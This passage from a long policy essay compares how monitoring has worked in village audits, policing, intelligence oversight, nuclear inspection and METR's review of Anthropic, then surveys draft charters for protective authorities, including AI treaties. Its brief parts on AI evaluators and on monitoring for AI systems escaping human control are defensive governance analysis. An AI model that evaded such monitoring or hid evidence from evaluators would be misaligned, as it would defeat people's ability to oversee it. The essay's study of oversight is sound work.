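Surveys from the two countries help explain why extra scrutiny by villagers did so little. In Java, Olken asked households how corrupt they thought the road project was. They were more suspicious where officials had inflated the price of materials, but their suspicions were almost unrelated to how much material or labor was missing. Nearly all of the theft was in quantities, so officials may have been stealing in the way their neighbors were least likely to notice. Anyone can ask what a truckload of gravel costs, but finding out how much gravel is in a road requires an engineer to dig into it.

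Researchers who visited clinics in Uganda unannounced found only about 29 percent of the staff there. Around 73 percent of households outside the program thought the community would find out if a health worker didn't come to work, and at the start of the trial 81 percent of household heads agreed that people like them had a say in how clinics provided care. But only about a third thought they had "a lot" or "some" power to improve that care. Raffler and colleagues also cite a 2015 national survey in which just 14 percent of Ugandans said that members of parliament or local councilors often or always tried their best to listen to people like them.

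None of these surveys covered a global controller or surveillance to prevent a catastrophe, so they can't show whether people would accept either, or what oversight they would want in return. They do show why a survey on a controller should include separate questions about whether people would notice an abuse and whether they think anyone would act on it.

### Cameras on police officers

Police officers are more like Bostrom's freedom officers than village road-builders are, because they can use force and must often decide quickly. For *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2019) worked with the Washington, DC, police department and randomly assigned cameras to 1,189 of 2,224 officers. They compared officers with and without cameras for at least seven months.

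The officers with cameras uploaded about 665 videos each per year, compared with 14 for the others, but they didn't behave measurably differently. The best estimate was that cameras led to 74 more uses of force a year per 1,000 officers, with a margin of error from about 97 fewer to 245 more. Cameras also had no clear effect on complaints or on arrests for disorderly conduct.

Yokum and colleagues consider several explanations for why they found no effect. Officers might get used to the camera, or forget about it in a tense moment. Officers without cameras often worked alongside officers who wore them, so the cameras might have improved both groups' behavior, but neither group's record changed after the cameras arrived. Officers may also have already expected bystanders to film them. If so, police cameras should matter more at night, when fewer other cameras are around, but the researchers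 found no effect then either. They measured use of force from officers' own reports, so they could not count unreported incidents.

Washington's result was not unusual. *Body cameras may have little effect on police and citizen behaviors* (2020) reports that a review of 30 studies found no clear or consistent effect on officers' use of force or arrests. Complaints fell, but this could be because officers treated people better or because people reported less. The research organization AIR (2025) says more broadly that there is little data to support any specific rule or training meant to reduce police violence.

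These results count against the idea that recording officials is enough to make them behave. They are weaker evidence against public oversight, because the Washington videos went into a database and not onto a public website. An officer could reasonably expect that nobody would watch most of them. Even if recording doesn't prevent abuse, it can help prove it afterwards, as Erik Crespo's secret recording did.

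### A committee that learned it had an audience

The members of the committee that sets American interest rates are probably the officials most like a controller's analysts, because they are experts who make difficult judgments on incomplete evidence. The Federal Reserve had long taped their meetings, but most members did not know that the staff kept transcripts. In 1993, under pressure from Congress, the committee agreed to publish the transcripts after about five years.

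In a 2018 paper, Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat used this change to test, among other things, the prediction from Prat's model that experts conform when the public can see their judgments. They used software to compare what members talked about before and after 1993. All the members lost their privacy at the same time, so the researchers compared newer members with experienced ones, assuming that newcomers had more need to build a reputation.

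Publication seems to have made the newer members prepare better. When the committee discussed the state of the economy, they covered more topics and cited more figures. But when it turned to interest rate decisions, they joined in less and kept closer to the subjects that the chairman, Alan Greenspan, raised. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the benefits probably outweighed the harms, because the newcomers' remarks had more influence on what others said later. However, the Federal Reserve also began announcing its decisions promptly in 1994, which could have changed the discussions too.

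Even when disclosure was delayed by five years, people did not speak as if nobody would ever know, so delayed disclosure might not keep a controller's analysts candid either. One possible remedy is to have each analyst write down a judgment before hearing the director's view, which would at least prevent them from simply following the director.

### When watching works

Monitoring had the clearest success in Java, where the monitors knew how to check accounts and voters could punish the officials. It had the least effect in the larger Ugandan trial, where villagers couldn't find the cause of a problem or punish anyone for it. This suggests that monitoring officials helps mainly when the monitors have some expertise and someone can impose a penalty.

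Several results don't fit this pattern neatly. The Javanese workers were not accountants, but missing wages fell by about half when more people came to the meetings. The workers knew what they had earned, so they didn't need accounting expertise to notice missing wages. The villagers in the first Ugandan trial could not dismiss anyone, yet their clinics improved a great deal. Perhaps health workers cared what their neighbors thought of them, or perhaps care was so bad that almost any attention would have helped.

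The Washington police are an exception that is harder to explain. Officers could face discipline, an independent office handled complaints, and the cameras gave investigators better evidence. Under the simple rule, the cameras should have improved their behavior. The rule holds only if the officers thought nobody would look at the videos, or if they were already behaving about as well as the threat of punishment could make them.

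Nobody set out to test the rule. Only the Javanese trial directly compared expert and public watchers, and none of the trials randomly varied the penalties. The rule is a reasonable guess from a handful of cases, and it might have been different if researchers had studied tax collectors or prison guards.

### From a village road to a global controller

None of these officials could abolish the bodies that checked them, whereas a controller might be able to. The trials therefore show how oversight affects officials who must accept it, but not how to make a powerful institution accept it.

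The officials in these trials also faced smaller temptations than a global controller would. A village head who might steal some gravel has a comfortable job to lose, so a modest chance of embarrassment can be enough to stop him. The evidence therefore applies best to a controller's minor abuses, such as an officer spying on a former girlfriend or an analyst not reading a file, and not to an attempt to seize permanent power.

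Abuse would also be harder to measure. Olken knew the audits had worked because he could dig up the road and compare it with the accounts. There is no obvious way to check a controller's secret archive like this, so if reported abuses fell, outsiders might not know whether officers were behaving better or hiding more. Planted violations, as in Rahman's model, could partly solve this problem, because the testers would know how many there were to find.

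The trials may, though, understate how well the public could monitor a global authority. They measured what happened when more ordinary villagers came to a meeting, in places with around 2,500 adults and perhaps nobody who knew how deep the gravel should be. The world has thousands of people who can read a laboratory report or check a cryptographic proof, and a few dozen of them might be enough to check a controller's records. They would still need somebody with the power to act on their findings, just as the villagers in Java depended on an election.

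## The record of secret agencies, inspectorates and AI laboratories

Spy agencies, nuclear inspectors and AI companies resemble a global controller more than a village road committee does. They deal with dangers that could kill a great many people, and they say that publishing some of their work would make those dangers worse. Nobody assigned their watchers at random, so their history can't show the effects of being watched as clearly as an experiment could, but it does show who noticed when something went wrong.

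### The telephone records program

Since 1978, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in the United States has heard the government's surveillance requests in private, usually with nobody arguing the other side. From 2006, its judges let the NSA collect Americans' telephone records in bulk. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. Analysts could search them only by starting from a number they had good reason to link to terrorism.

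In January 2009, government lawyers told the court that the NSA had been breaking this rule. Every day it compared new records with an alert list of about 17,800 numbers, fewer than 2,000 of which had met the standard. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that the agency had "so frequently and systemically violated" the rules that they had never worked properly. For several months he made the NSA ask permission for each search. The court was stricter than its critics might expect, but it had relied on the government to report the violations, which took more than two and a half years.

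The intelligence committees in Congress knew about the program too. At a public hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, "not wittingly". Wyden knew this was false, but secrecy rules kept him from telling the public. The public found out in June, when *The Guardian* published one of the court's orders, which Edward Snowden had leaked.

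The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a small federal watchdog whose members have security clearances, then examined the program. Its January 2014 report found no case in which the telephone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In one case they had arguably helped identify an unknown suspect, but he wasn't planning an attack. The board also concluded, by three votes to two, that the program had no adequate legal basis. An appeals court agreed in 2015, and Congress ended the bulk collection that year. It also let the secret court call on outside lawyers to argue against the government.

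One of the dissenters, Rachel Brand, argued that such a program might be worth keeping even if it hadn't stopped an attack yet. That is possible, and the board couldn't count plotters who had stayed off the telephone out of fear. But officials could defend any unused power this way, and a global controller would have even more unused powers than the NSA. It was more useful to do as the board did, which was to ask the agencies for their best examples and check each one against the secret files.

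The court had caught the NSA breaking the rules, but it did not publicly question whether the program should exist. It did not write a full opinion explaining why the program was legal until August 2013, seven years after first approving it and two months after the leak. Outsiders had been unable to challenge the legal theory because they had never seen it.

### The FBI's searches

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, another surveillance power, has been publicly debated for longer. It lets agencies require American companies to hand over the communications of foreigners believed to be abroad, including messages from Americans. The FBI can search these communications for an American's name or email address, generally without a warrant.

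Justice Department auditors reviewed samples of these searches and reported the improper ones to the secret court. A court opinion unsealed in May 2023 described about 278,000 improper searches over several years. FBI staff had looked up people arrested at protests after the murder of George Floyd, and in one case 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Few of these people could have complained, because they had no way of knowing about the searches.

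The FBI began tightening its rules in 2021. Until then, its systems had searched the Section 702 data by default, so an agent could break the rules without meaning to. Afterwards, agents had to choose to include the data, and large batches of searches needed a lawyer's approval. According to the intelligence agencies' annual transparency reports, searches for Americans fell from almost 3 million in the year to November 2021 to about 57,000 two years later, and to about 5,500 the year after that. These totals include proper searches, which were presumably the majority. The auditors and the court probably deserve most of the credit, since the changes began before the public saw the opinion. The default setting also seems to have mattered a lot, and an outsider could check such a setting without reading anyone's email.

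Congress has a stronger check because Section 702 expires unless lawmakers renew it. In April 2024, a proposal to require a warrant for searches about Americans failed in the House of Representatives on a 212 to 212 tie. Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reports that on June 11, 2026, the House failed to pass even a short extension of Section 702 before leaving for a recess. Members of both parties opposed the extension, according to ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026).

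The law lapsed the next day, but the surveillance continued. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that the secret court approves the program for a year at a time, and that each approval stays valid for its full term even if the law expires. The court had last approved the program in March. In November, the heads of the intelligence agencies and the attorney general asked Congress to restore the law. As of November 18, it was undecided whether the annual defense bill would include the renewal. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that privacy advocates accused two senior Democrats of ignoring the midterm voters by trying to pass the renewal before the newly elected members arrived.

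A global controller's founders could copy the expiry date, but they would have to make sure the controller's powers actually stopped on that date. Otherwise officials could get a year's approval just before the deadline and use the year to lobby for renewal.

The oversight board has proved easier to stop than the surveillance. In January 2025, President Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving one member, too few for the board to vote on a report like the one in 2014. The board had access to secret files and staff with security clearances, but it depended on the goodwill of the president whose agencies it watched.

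### European overseers

European countries rely more on permanent specialist bodies. The European Union's Agency for Fundamental Rights compared these bodies after the Snowden leaks and found that their powers varied greatly and that they were often short of technical expertise.

Britain's overseers dealt with a failure that hardly any outsider could have noticed. MI5, the domestic security service, had kept intercepted data in computer systems without proper controls on copying and deletion. In 2019 it told the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge with a staff of inspectors. The public learned of the problem that June through a lawsuit by the campaign group Liberty. In 2023 a tribunal ruled that MI5 had held such data unlawfully from late 2014 until April 2019. The inspectors had visited MI5 throughout much of that period, so professional overseers can also miss problems for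 years, especially when the agency doesn't disclose them.

In August 2020, the board that supervises Denmark's intelligence services announced that the foreign intelligence service had withheld important information from it and given it false information. The board had relied on material that one or more insiders brought to it. The government suspended the head of the service, but in December 2021 a commission of judges found no basis for the board's main criticisms. Both the board and the commission had seen the files, but most of the evidence is secret, so the public can't easily tell which was right.

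The German case more closely resembles that of the American telephone records. The Snowden leaks prompted a parliamentary inquiry, which found that the foreign intelligence service, the BND, had used search terms supplied by the NSA that targeted European governments and companies. Parliament's oversight panel hadn't known. Journalists then challenged the law on foreign surveillance, and in 2020 the Constitutional Court ruled it unconstitutional, partly because independent control was too weak. A new council with judges and binding powers began work in 2022. Although the journalists couldn't have audited the BND's search terms, they could argue in open court that foreigners have rights, which the overseers had not been set up to protect.

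In all of these cases, people with clearances were better than outsiders at finding violations of the rules but worse at challenging the rules themselves. Outsiders mostly needed a leak before they could challenge the rules. If a controller published its rules from the start, outsiders could challenge them without waiting for a leak.

### Iraq's hidden uranium program

Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, have to watch governments that may be trying to deceive them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps most of its inspection data confidential, because states would be less willing to let its inspectors in if it published everything. It reports its conclusions to its member states and publishes a summary.

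Before 1991, the IAEA inspected Iraq about twice a year and found nothing seriously wrong. Its inspectors counted the declared nuclear material at the Tuwaitha research center and confirmed that it was all there. Elsewhere on the same site, and at secret sites around the country, Iraqi scientists were trying to enrich uranium for a bomb.

After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere in the country. In June 1991, they photographed trucks carrying huge magnets for enriching uranium while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads. Iraq admitted the following month that it had an enrichment program.

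Publishing the earlier inspection data would have helped very little, because the data, though probably accurate, described only the buildings that Iraq had declared. The inspectors needed to look in more places. Some outsiders had useful clues, including the European companies that sold Iraq equipment and the customs officers who in 1990 intercepted nuclear trigger components bound for Baghdad. The IAEA had no good way to put such clues together.

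The International Atomic Energy Agency changed its methods after the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors began wiping surfaces to collect microscopic traces of nuclear material, and the agency made more use of satellite images and information from governments. From 1997, it asked states to sign an additional agreement that gives inspectors access to more sites. Anyone watching a global authority would need the same kind of access to find anything the authority had not declared.

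### North Korea's tests

The new methods soon worked in North Korea, at least for detection. In 1992, samples from its Yongbyon nuclear complex suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. The United States showed the IAEA's governing board satellite pictures of what looked like hidden waste sites. When the agency demanded to inspect the sites, North Korea refused and announced it would leave the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. It expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002 and exploded its first nuclear device in October 2006.

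By 2006, others could also watch for nuclear tests. The 1996 treaty banning them has never come into force, but its organization runs a worldwide network of sensors that detect explosions and sample the air for radioactive gases. It sends the data to all the states that have signed so they can analyze it themselves. More than twenty of its stations detected the 2006 explosion, even though the network was unfinished. About two weeks later, a station in northern Canada found traces of radioactive xenon consistent with a North Korean test. Universities and geological surveys also recorded the tremor on their own instruments.

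Wide access to the data was most useful in a case where there may have been no explosion. In 2012, the Swedish scientist Lars-Erik De Geer argued from radioactive traces that North Korea had carried out two small secret tests in 2010. Seismologists searched their records for matching tremors. Two Chinese researchers reported a small event on May 12, 2010, that they took to be a nuclear test, but others later concluded that it was more likely an earthquake. If only one laboratory had had access to the data, it might have made a false accusation that nobody else could check, or kept a correct one to itself.

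Seismic records are unusually safe to share because they can show that somebody set off a bomb but are almost no help in building one. A controller could often find similarly safe evidence to share, such as readings from a public sensor that show when its aircraft take off but not where they are going.

None of this stopped North Korea, which has now tested six nuclear devices. The evidence was good enough for the Security Council to impose sanctions, but China and Russia limited how harsh they could be, and nobody wanted a war. Sharing the data with more states made the facts harder to deny, but it didn't give anyone more power to act on them.

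### METR inside Anthropic

AI companies have recently begun letting outsiders examine their secrets. The best-documented case is Anthropic's arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. One of the main questions was how much AI is speeding up the development of better AI, because a large speedup could produce dangerous abilities before anyone has prepared for them.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything, because some of the information would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives evaluators deep access and lets them publish their conclusions. A controller with expert inspectors might do something similar.

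In May, METR (2026) had already reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that argued there was very little risk of a catastrophe from the company's models automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the report's evidence was inadequate. The argument relied on a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed. It was persuaded by other evidence, some of which came from outside Anthropic, such as METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

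The August risk report had a subtler problem. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the public version said AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version put the central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher than two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public sentence was arguably true, but only someone who could compare the two versions could have seen how close the estimate was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

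METR then spent eleven weeks, from August to October, on a larger investigation of Anthropic. It saw internal scores for unreleased models, data on training and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. It did not try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

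The public can check only part of that conclusion. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. The remaining benchmark scores give a rate of about 1.9, but Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. A reader with only the public numbers could reasonably believe that very little had changed. METR's greater confidence comes partly from evidence it can't show, and it admits that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

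### What METR was free to say

Unlike Senator Wyden, METR had the right to tell the public that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly how much is missing. These disclosures reveal little of what the company wants to keep secret, and a controller's inspectors should probably have the same right to make them.

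The terms of outside reviews have varied. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review altogether, although the company redacted nothing. The review drew only on Anthropic's internal report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of four companies, likewise reported no important redactions beyond those it noted. Anthropic redacted heavily when it gave METR the deepest access. There may well be a trade-off between access and publication, since a watcher who sees more also sees more that the company wants to hide. If Anthropic had promised to publish whatever METR saw, it would probably have shown METR less.

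Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of Britain's House of Commons, tried to get the missing evidence by asking for the full text. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in a letter dated December 4, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, because the material could speed up other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off. The letter gives no date for releasing the material.

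Byrne (2026) replied the same day in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. Byrne has the stronger case. The risk of helping competitors is a good reason not to publish the evidence, but a much weaker reason not to show it to a few legislators who would keep it secret, though the company could still worry about leaks. When METR is the only outside reader, nobody can tell whether it interpreted the evidence well, and its own staff were not unanimous. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also wants the US Congress to see the full report and endorses a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. Unlike METR, Congress could compel an answer.

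METR's independence is also in dispute. Before the investigation was finished, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was no real check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant in that position would have to step aside. The criticism of the August report is evidence that METR doesn't simply protect Anthropic, but a company that disliked the next report could still end the arrangement.

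METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that people can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on judgments they can't examine. Bank examiners can verify accounts privately because everyone already agrees on how to do accounts. Nobody has settled how to measure whether an AI might escape human control, so other scientists need to see the evidence to improve the methods. A global controller would face the same problem in its early years, before anyone has worked out how to judge it.

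Insiders also miss problems. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) points out that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the programs that screen a model's use. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and it affected the company's assessment of chemical and biological risks. The public knows about the gap because Anthropic chose to report it.

### Failures nobody found

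These cases may overstate the role of leaks and whistleblowers in correcting abuses. A leak makes the news, while an auditor who quietly fixes a problem may leave only a classified memo. The cases also leave out abuses that nobody discovered. They therefore exaggerate the failure rate of the secret bodies that outsiders have examined closely, but they could still understate the total amount of abuse.

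A controller could roughly estimate how many abuses its watchers miss by comparing the abuses that two groups of watchers find. Biologists use the same method to count fish, by catching, marking and releasing some and then fishing again. Suppose auditors find 40 abuses, public complaints reveal 30, and 12 abuses are on both lists. The auditors caught 12 of the 30 that the public found, or 40 percent. If they caught the same share of all abuses, there were about 100 in total, and 42 are on neither list. The estimate would be too low if both groups tended to notice the same obvious abuses, which is likely. It also assumes that neither group gets its cases from the other.

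Successes are even harder to count. The oversight board could look for plots stopped using the telephone records, but nobody can list the governments that gave up on a bomb because they expected inspectors. South Africa dismantled its bombs and then let the IAEA in to check, which suggests that inspections can reassure the world but doesn't show how many countries they have deterred.

All of these bodies also answered to somebody stronger. Congress could end the telephone program, and a German court could strike down a law. Governments regulate Anthropic, and its competitors can hire away its staff. Iraq had hidden its weapons program until a coalition of armies defeated it. The watchers were often late, but when they found something, they could usually take it to an institution that the people they were watching did not control.

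## Draft charters for protective authorities, 1946 to 2026

A global controller would have no stronger institution above it unless its charter created one. People have drafted plans for protective authorities since the first atomic bombs. The plans differ in what the authority could forbid, who would see its evidence, what it would publish and when, who could overrule it, and how fast it could act.

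### Owning the uranium

In March 1946, the US State Department published a plan for the international control of atomic energy, known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report after the two officials who led the work. The report, which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer helped write, concluded that a treaty banning the bomb would fail if it relied only on inspectors. A plant that enriches uranium for power can also enrich it for bombs. Inspectors would need to know as much as the engineers they were checking, and few good scientists would want to spend their careers on inspection.

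The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium supply and run every dangerous plant itself. Countries could do safer work, such as medical research, under license. Violations would be easier to detect because only the authority could lawfully enrich uranium, so anyone else doing it would be breaking the rules, whatever their stated purpose.

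The authority would also spread its plants among many countries. A government that seized the plants on its territory would gain no great lead, because other governments could seize theirs. This was meant to protect countries from each other, but it would presumably have limited the authority too, since it could hardly have kept a plant against the host country's will.

### Baruch and the veto

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American position, and Baruch took a tougher version to the United Nations that June. Under the Baruch Plan, violators would face fixed punishments, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape them. The United States would share its secrets in stages and give up its bombs once the system worked.

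Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and the veto would stay. The Soviet government feared that a body with a pro-American majority would own its mines and inspect its industry. That fear was reasonable, although the Soviets were also secretly working on a bomb, which inspectors might have found. The Americans had reason to be suspicious too, because a ban without inspection would have disarmed only the country known to have bombs.

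In December 1946, ten members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for a report based on the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan never took effect, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Dean Acheson thought Baruch's demand for punishment added little, because punishing a great power for breaking the treaty would have meant war under any voting rule. A controller able to overrule any state could punish a great power without a war, so its voting rules would matter much more.

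The two sides argued mainly about how closely the authority could watch countries, and paid much less attention to how anyone would watch the authority itself. The plan's section on disclosures covers what the United States would tell the authority, but sets no date for the authority to tell the public anything.

### The X-risk police

Baruch's authority would have dealt with one technology, whereas Turchin's (2014) chart, *All Possible Ways to Prevent Human Extinction Risks*, sketches a "worldwide risk prevention authority" for every danger. The chart gives little detail about this authority beyond its name. An "X-risk police" (X-risk is short for existential risk) would have a quick-response center, worldwide video surveillance, an AI expert system and "robots for emergency liquidation". "Liquidation" here probably means cleaning up after a disaster, as it would in Russian.

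The chart names nobody to oversee the authority. It puts openness in a separate branch, "decentralized risk monitoring", which includes Brin's transparent society, whistle-blowers, hacker groups and prizes for identifying risks. People in this branch would look for dangerous projects, and nothing in the chart directs them to watch the police.

In *Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks*, Turchin (2018) describes a sequence of research, international law, the authority, and finally automated "active shields". He warns that any resulting world government could be uncontrollable. He also thinks large institutions tend to predict badly and therefore use too much force. If he is right, a controller's past predictions would be worth publishing, because a poor record would be an early warning of excessive force.

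Turchin thinks decentralized monitoring would handle new risks better than governments, which adapt slowly, but would be weak against anyone determined to keep a secret. A charter could combine decentralized monitoring with policing by giving whistle-blowers and volunteers the right to examine the police.

### A treaty against superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) provide a much more detailed draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which fears that AI much smarter than humans could wipe out humanity. Under their treaty, countries would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ calculations, a little less than some well-known models of 2025 had used. Smaller runs above 10²² would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors.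 Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility.

A limit on chips alone would not work for long. The drafters cite an estimate that the computation needed to train an AI to a given level falls by two thirds each year. At that rate, training that took 16 chips would take less than one after three years, and inspectors might have to monitor home computers. The drafters foresaw this kind of scope creep, so to limit surveillance, the treaty would also ban some AI research, as well as teaching or publishing it.

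An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would supervise a technical body. In an emergency, the body's director could tighten the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. This is a sensible way to allow quick action without letting emergency powers become permanent. The final text should also forbid the director from issuing a nearly identical order after the first one lapses.

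If someone reported a secret project, the country concerned would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. Until then, officials could search vehicles leaving the site, which might stop people from removing chips but not from deleting files. Each country would face at most twenty such inspections a year. The council would have to approve each one unanimously, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. This is close to the veto that Baruch wanted to abolish. The draft partly compensates for this by having both countries run their own intelligence efforts and receive everything the technical body learns.

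Each of the two governments could also veto the technical body's decisions, apparently including an order to pause a training run. Starting a large run would therefore require both governments, but either could block a pause. This is the opposite of requiring five trustees to open someone's data but only three to shut down a search.

The treaty would give whistle-blowers asylum and void any contract meant to silence them. But it defines whistle-blowers as people who inform the coalition or a member government, and its examples of what they might report, such as hidden chips and false declarations, all involve evading the ban. An inspector who told a newspaper that the council was covering something up would apparently not qualify.

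For protecting secrets, the drafters point to an intelligence-sharing rule that requires an agency to get the supplier's permission before passing information on, potentially even to an oversight body. A global authority should not copy this rule, because any government that supplied evidence could keep the overseers from seeing it.

Scher and colleagues admit that officials could use parts of the system for authoritarian ends. They reply that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. This is a good argument against doing nothing, but a weaker one against a milder law.

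### Amodei's proposals and the talks with China

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a milder law. In June 2026, he argued that the release of unsafe models should be "blocked or reversed", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In a framework published that month, Anthropic (2026) wrote that transparency gives governments and the public a record of the risks but is not enough. Under the framework, which Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* summarizes, developers would publish regular risk reports and engage at least one independent evaluator.

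In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) went further in November, proposing that Congress require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, and that the government be able to block risky training. He opposes a general pause and instead proposes that companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic already runs a 14-day version of this wait. METR's investigation of Anthropic took eleven weeks, so an equally thorough one would fit into 90 days but not into 60 or 14.

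David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape the rules for their own benefit. Large companies can afford evaluators more easily than small ones, so the plan could protect Anthropic from new competitors even if Amodei is sincere. Exempting small developers and preventing companies from choosing their own evaluators would both reduce this problem without giving up outside testing. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for his proposals outside Anthropic.

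Some Democrats want a stronger regulator. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the Ban Superintelligence Act, a bill that would require laboratories to get permits from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence. They would have to give its secretary complete access to their buildings and computers, and the worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years. The secretary's office could also define "advanced" AI and change the definition over time, which would let it set the limits of its own power. A controller's charter should leave those limits to someone else.

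An American regulator would at least answer to Congress, and companies could presumably challenge its decisions in court. But it would have little power over laboratories in China. Amodei wants the two countries to cooperate on safety, and has welcomed White House steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline would inform only governments, so the public might never hear about an incident that both governments preferred to keep quiet. When Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. They announced no inspectors or shared authority.

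### Bodies that could only judge or watch

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, think evaluators inside a laboratory are a good start but too weak. A bank supervisor doesn't depend on the bank for pay, can escalate from a question to an order, and can ultimately freeze a product. They want AI supervisors to have similar powers eventually. For now, they ask laboratories to answer three questions in public:

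1. Which person inside the company can stop a risky decision, and who is responsible if it goes ahead?
2. Which outsiders review the decision, and what power do they have if they object?
3. What will the company do once AI is producing new AI too quickly for people to review?

An acceptable answer must include a named person, a date and a number. It must also describe a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation, or admit that there hasn't been one.

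A new body of five to seven people would judge the answers. It would publish every answer with the body's verdict and reasons and the laboratory's response. No laboratory or fund under judgment could have a seat, and no contributor could supply more than 20 percent of the money, so no single withdrawal would bankrupt the body. Only a majority of the other members could remove someone, so removing an honest member of a seven-person body would require winning over four of the other six.

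The body could not stop anything, but Rosenbacke and colleagues hope that customers and investors would avoid laboratories with bad answers. A global controller would have no customers, and its funders would be governments that might have reasons to ignore a bad verdict. Three of the authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have some stake in the idea.

Two of their smaller ideas would work well for a controller. Officials could classify the content of a decision record, but never the fact that it exists. Laboratories would also publish how long each model took to build and how long independent experts took to check it. A controller could similarly publish how long its operations and their reviews took, and how many operations were still awaiting review. A growing backlog would show that its watchers were falling behind, without revealing any targets.

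The monitoring body that *Signals in the Noise* proposes would have even less formal power. It would look for AI systems escaping human control, mostly using sources it can access without any company's permission, such as conversations that users post online. The researchers interviewed 14 specialists and identified 12 kinds of evidence. They think the most useful thing anyone could provide is steady funding from outside the industry. They call open sources "complementary, not primary", because such sources cannot reveal a loss of control in real time or with high confidence.

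One of the twelve kinds, purchases and budgets, could also help outsiders watch a controller. It can show that an institution is drifting from its purpose, for example if a body with a mandate to detect radiation starts buying face recognition software. The charter would have to require the controller to publish its purchases, at least in broad categories.

### Permission or alarm

These plans differ partly on the purpose of openness. William Saunders's *Principles for the AGI Race* sets out rules for people building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly what a human can. Saunders, who spent three years at OpenAI, draws on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs without most of Congress knowing. The physicist Leo Szilard and others petitioned President Truman to offer Japan terms before using the bomb, but the petition never reached him.

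Saunders concludes that developers should seek "as broad and legitimate authority" for dangerous decisions as they can, and refuse to give power to anyone whom others can't hold to account. He accepts some secrecy, but thinks fears of leaks should be based on a specific threat supported by current intelligence. Developers can also ask people about hypothetical cases in advance. A controller could likewise ask a citizens' assembly, years ahead and without describing a method, how far the controller may go if someone discovers an easy way to destroy a city.

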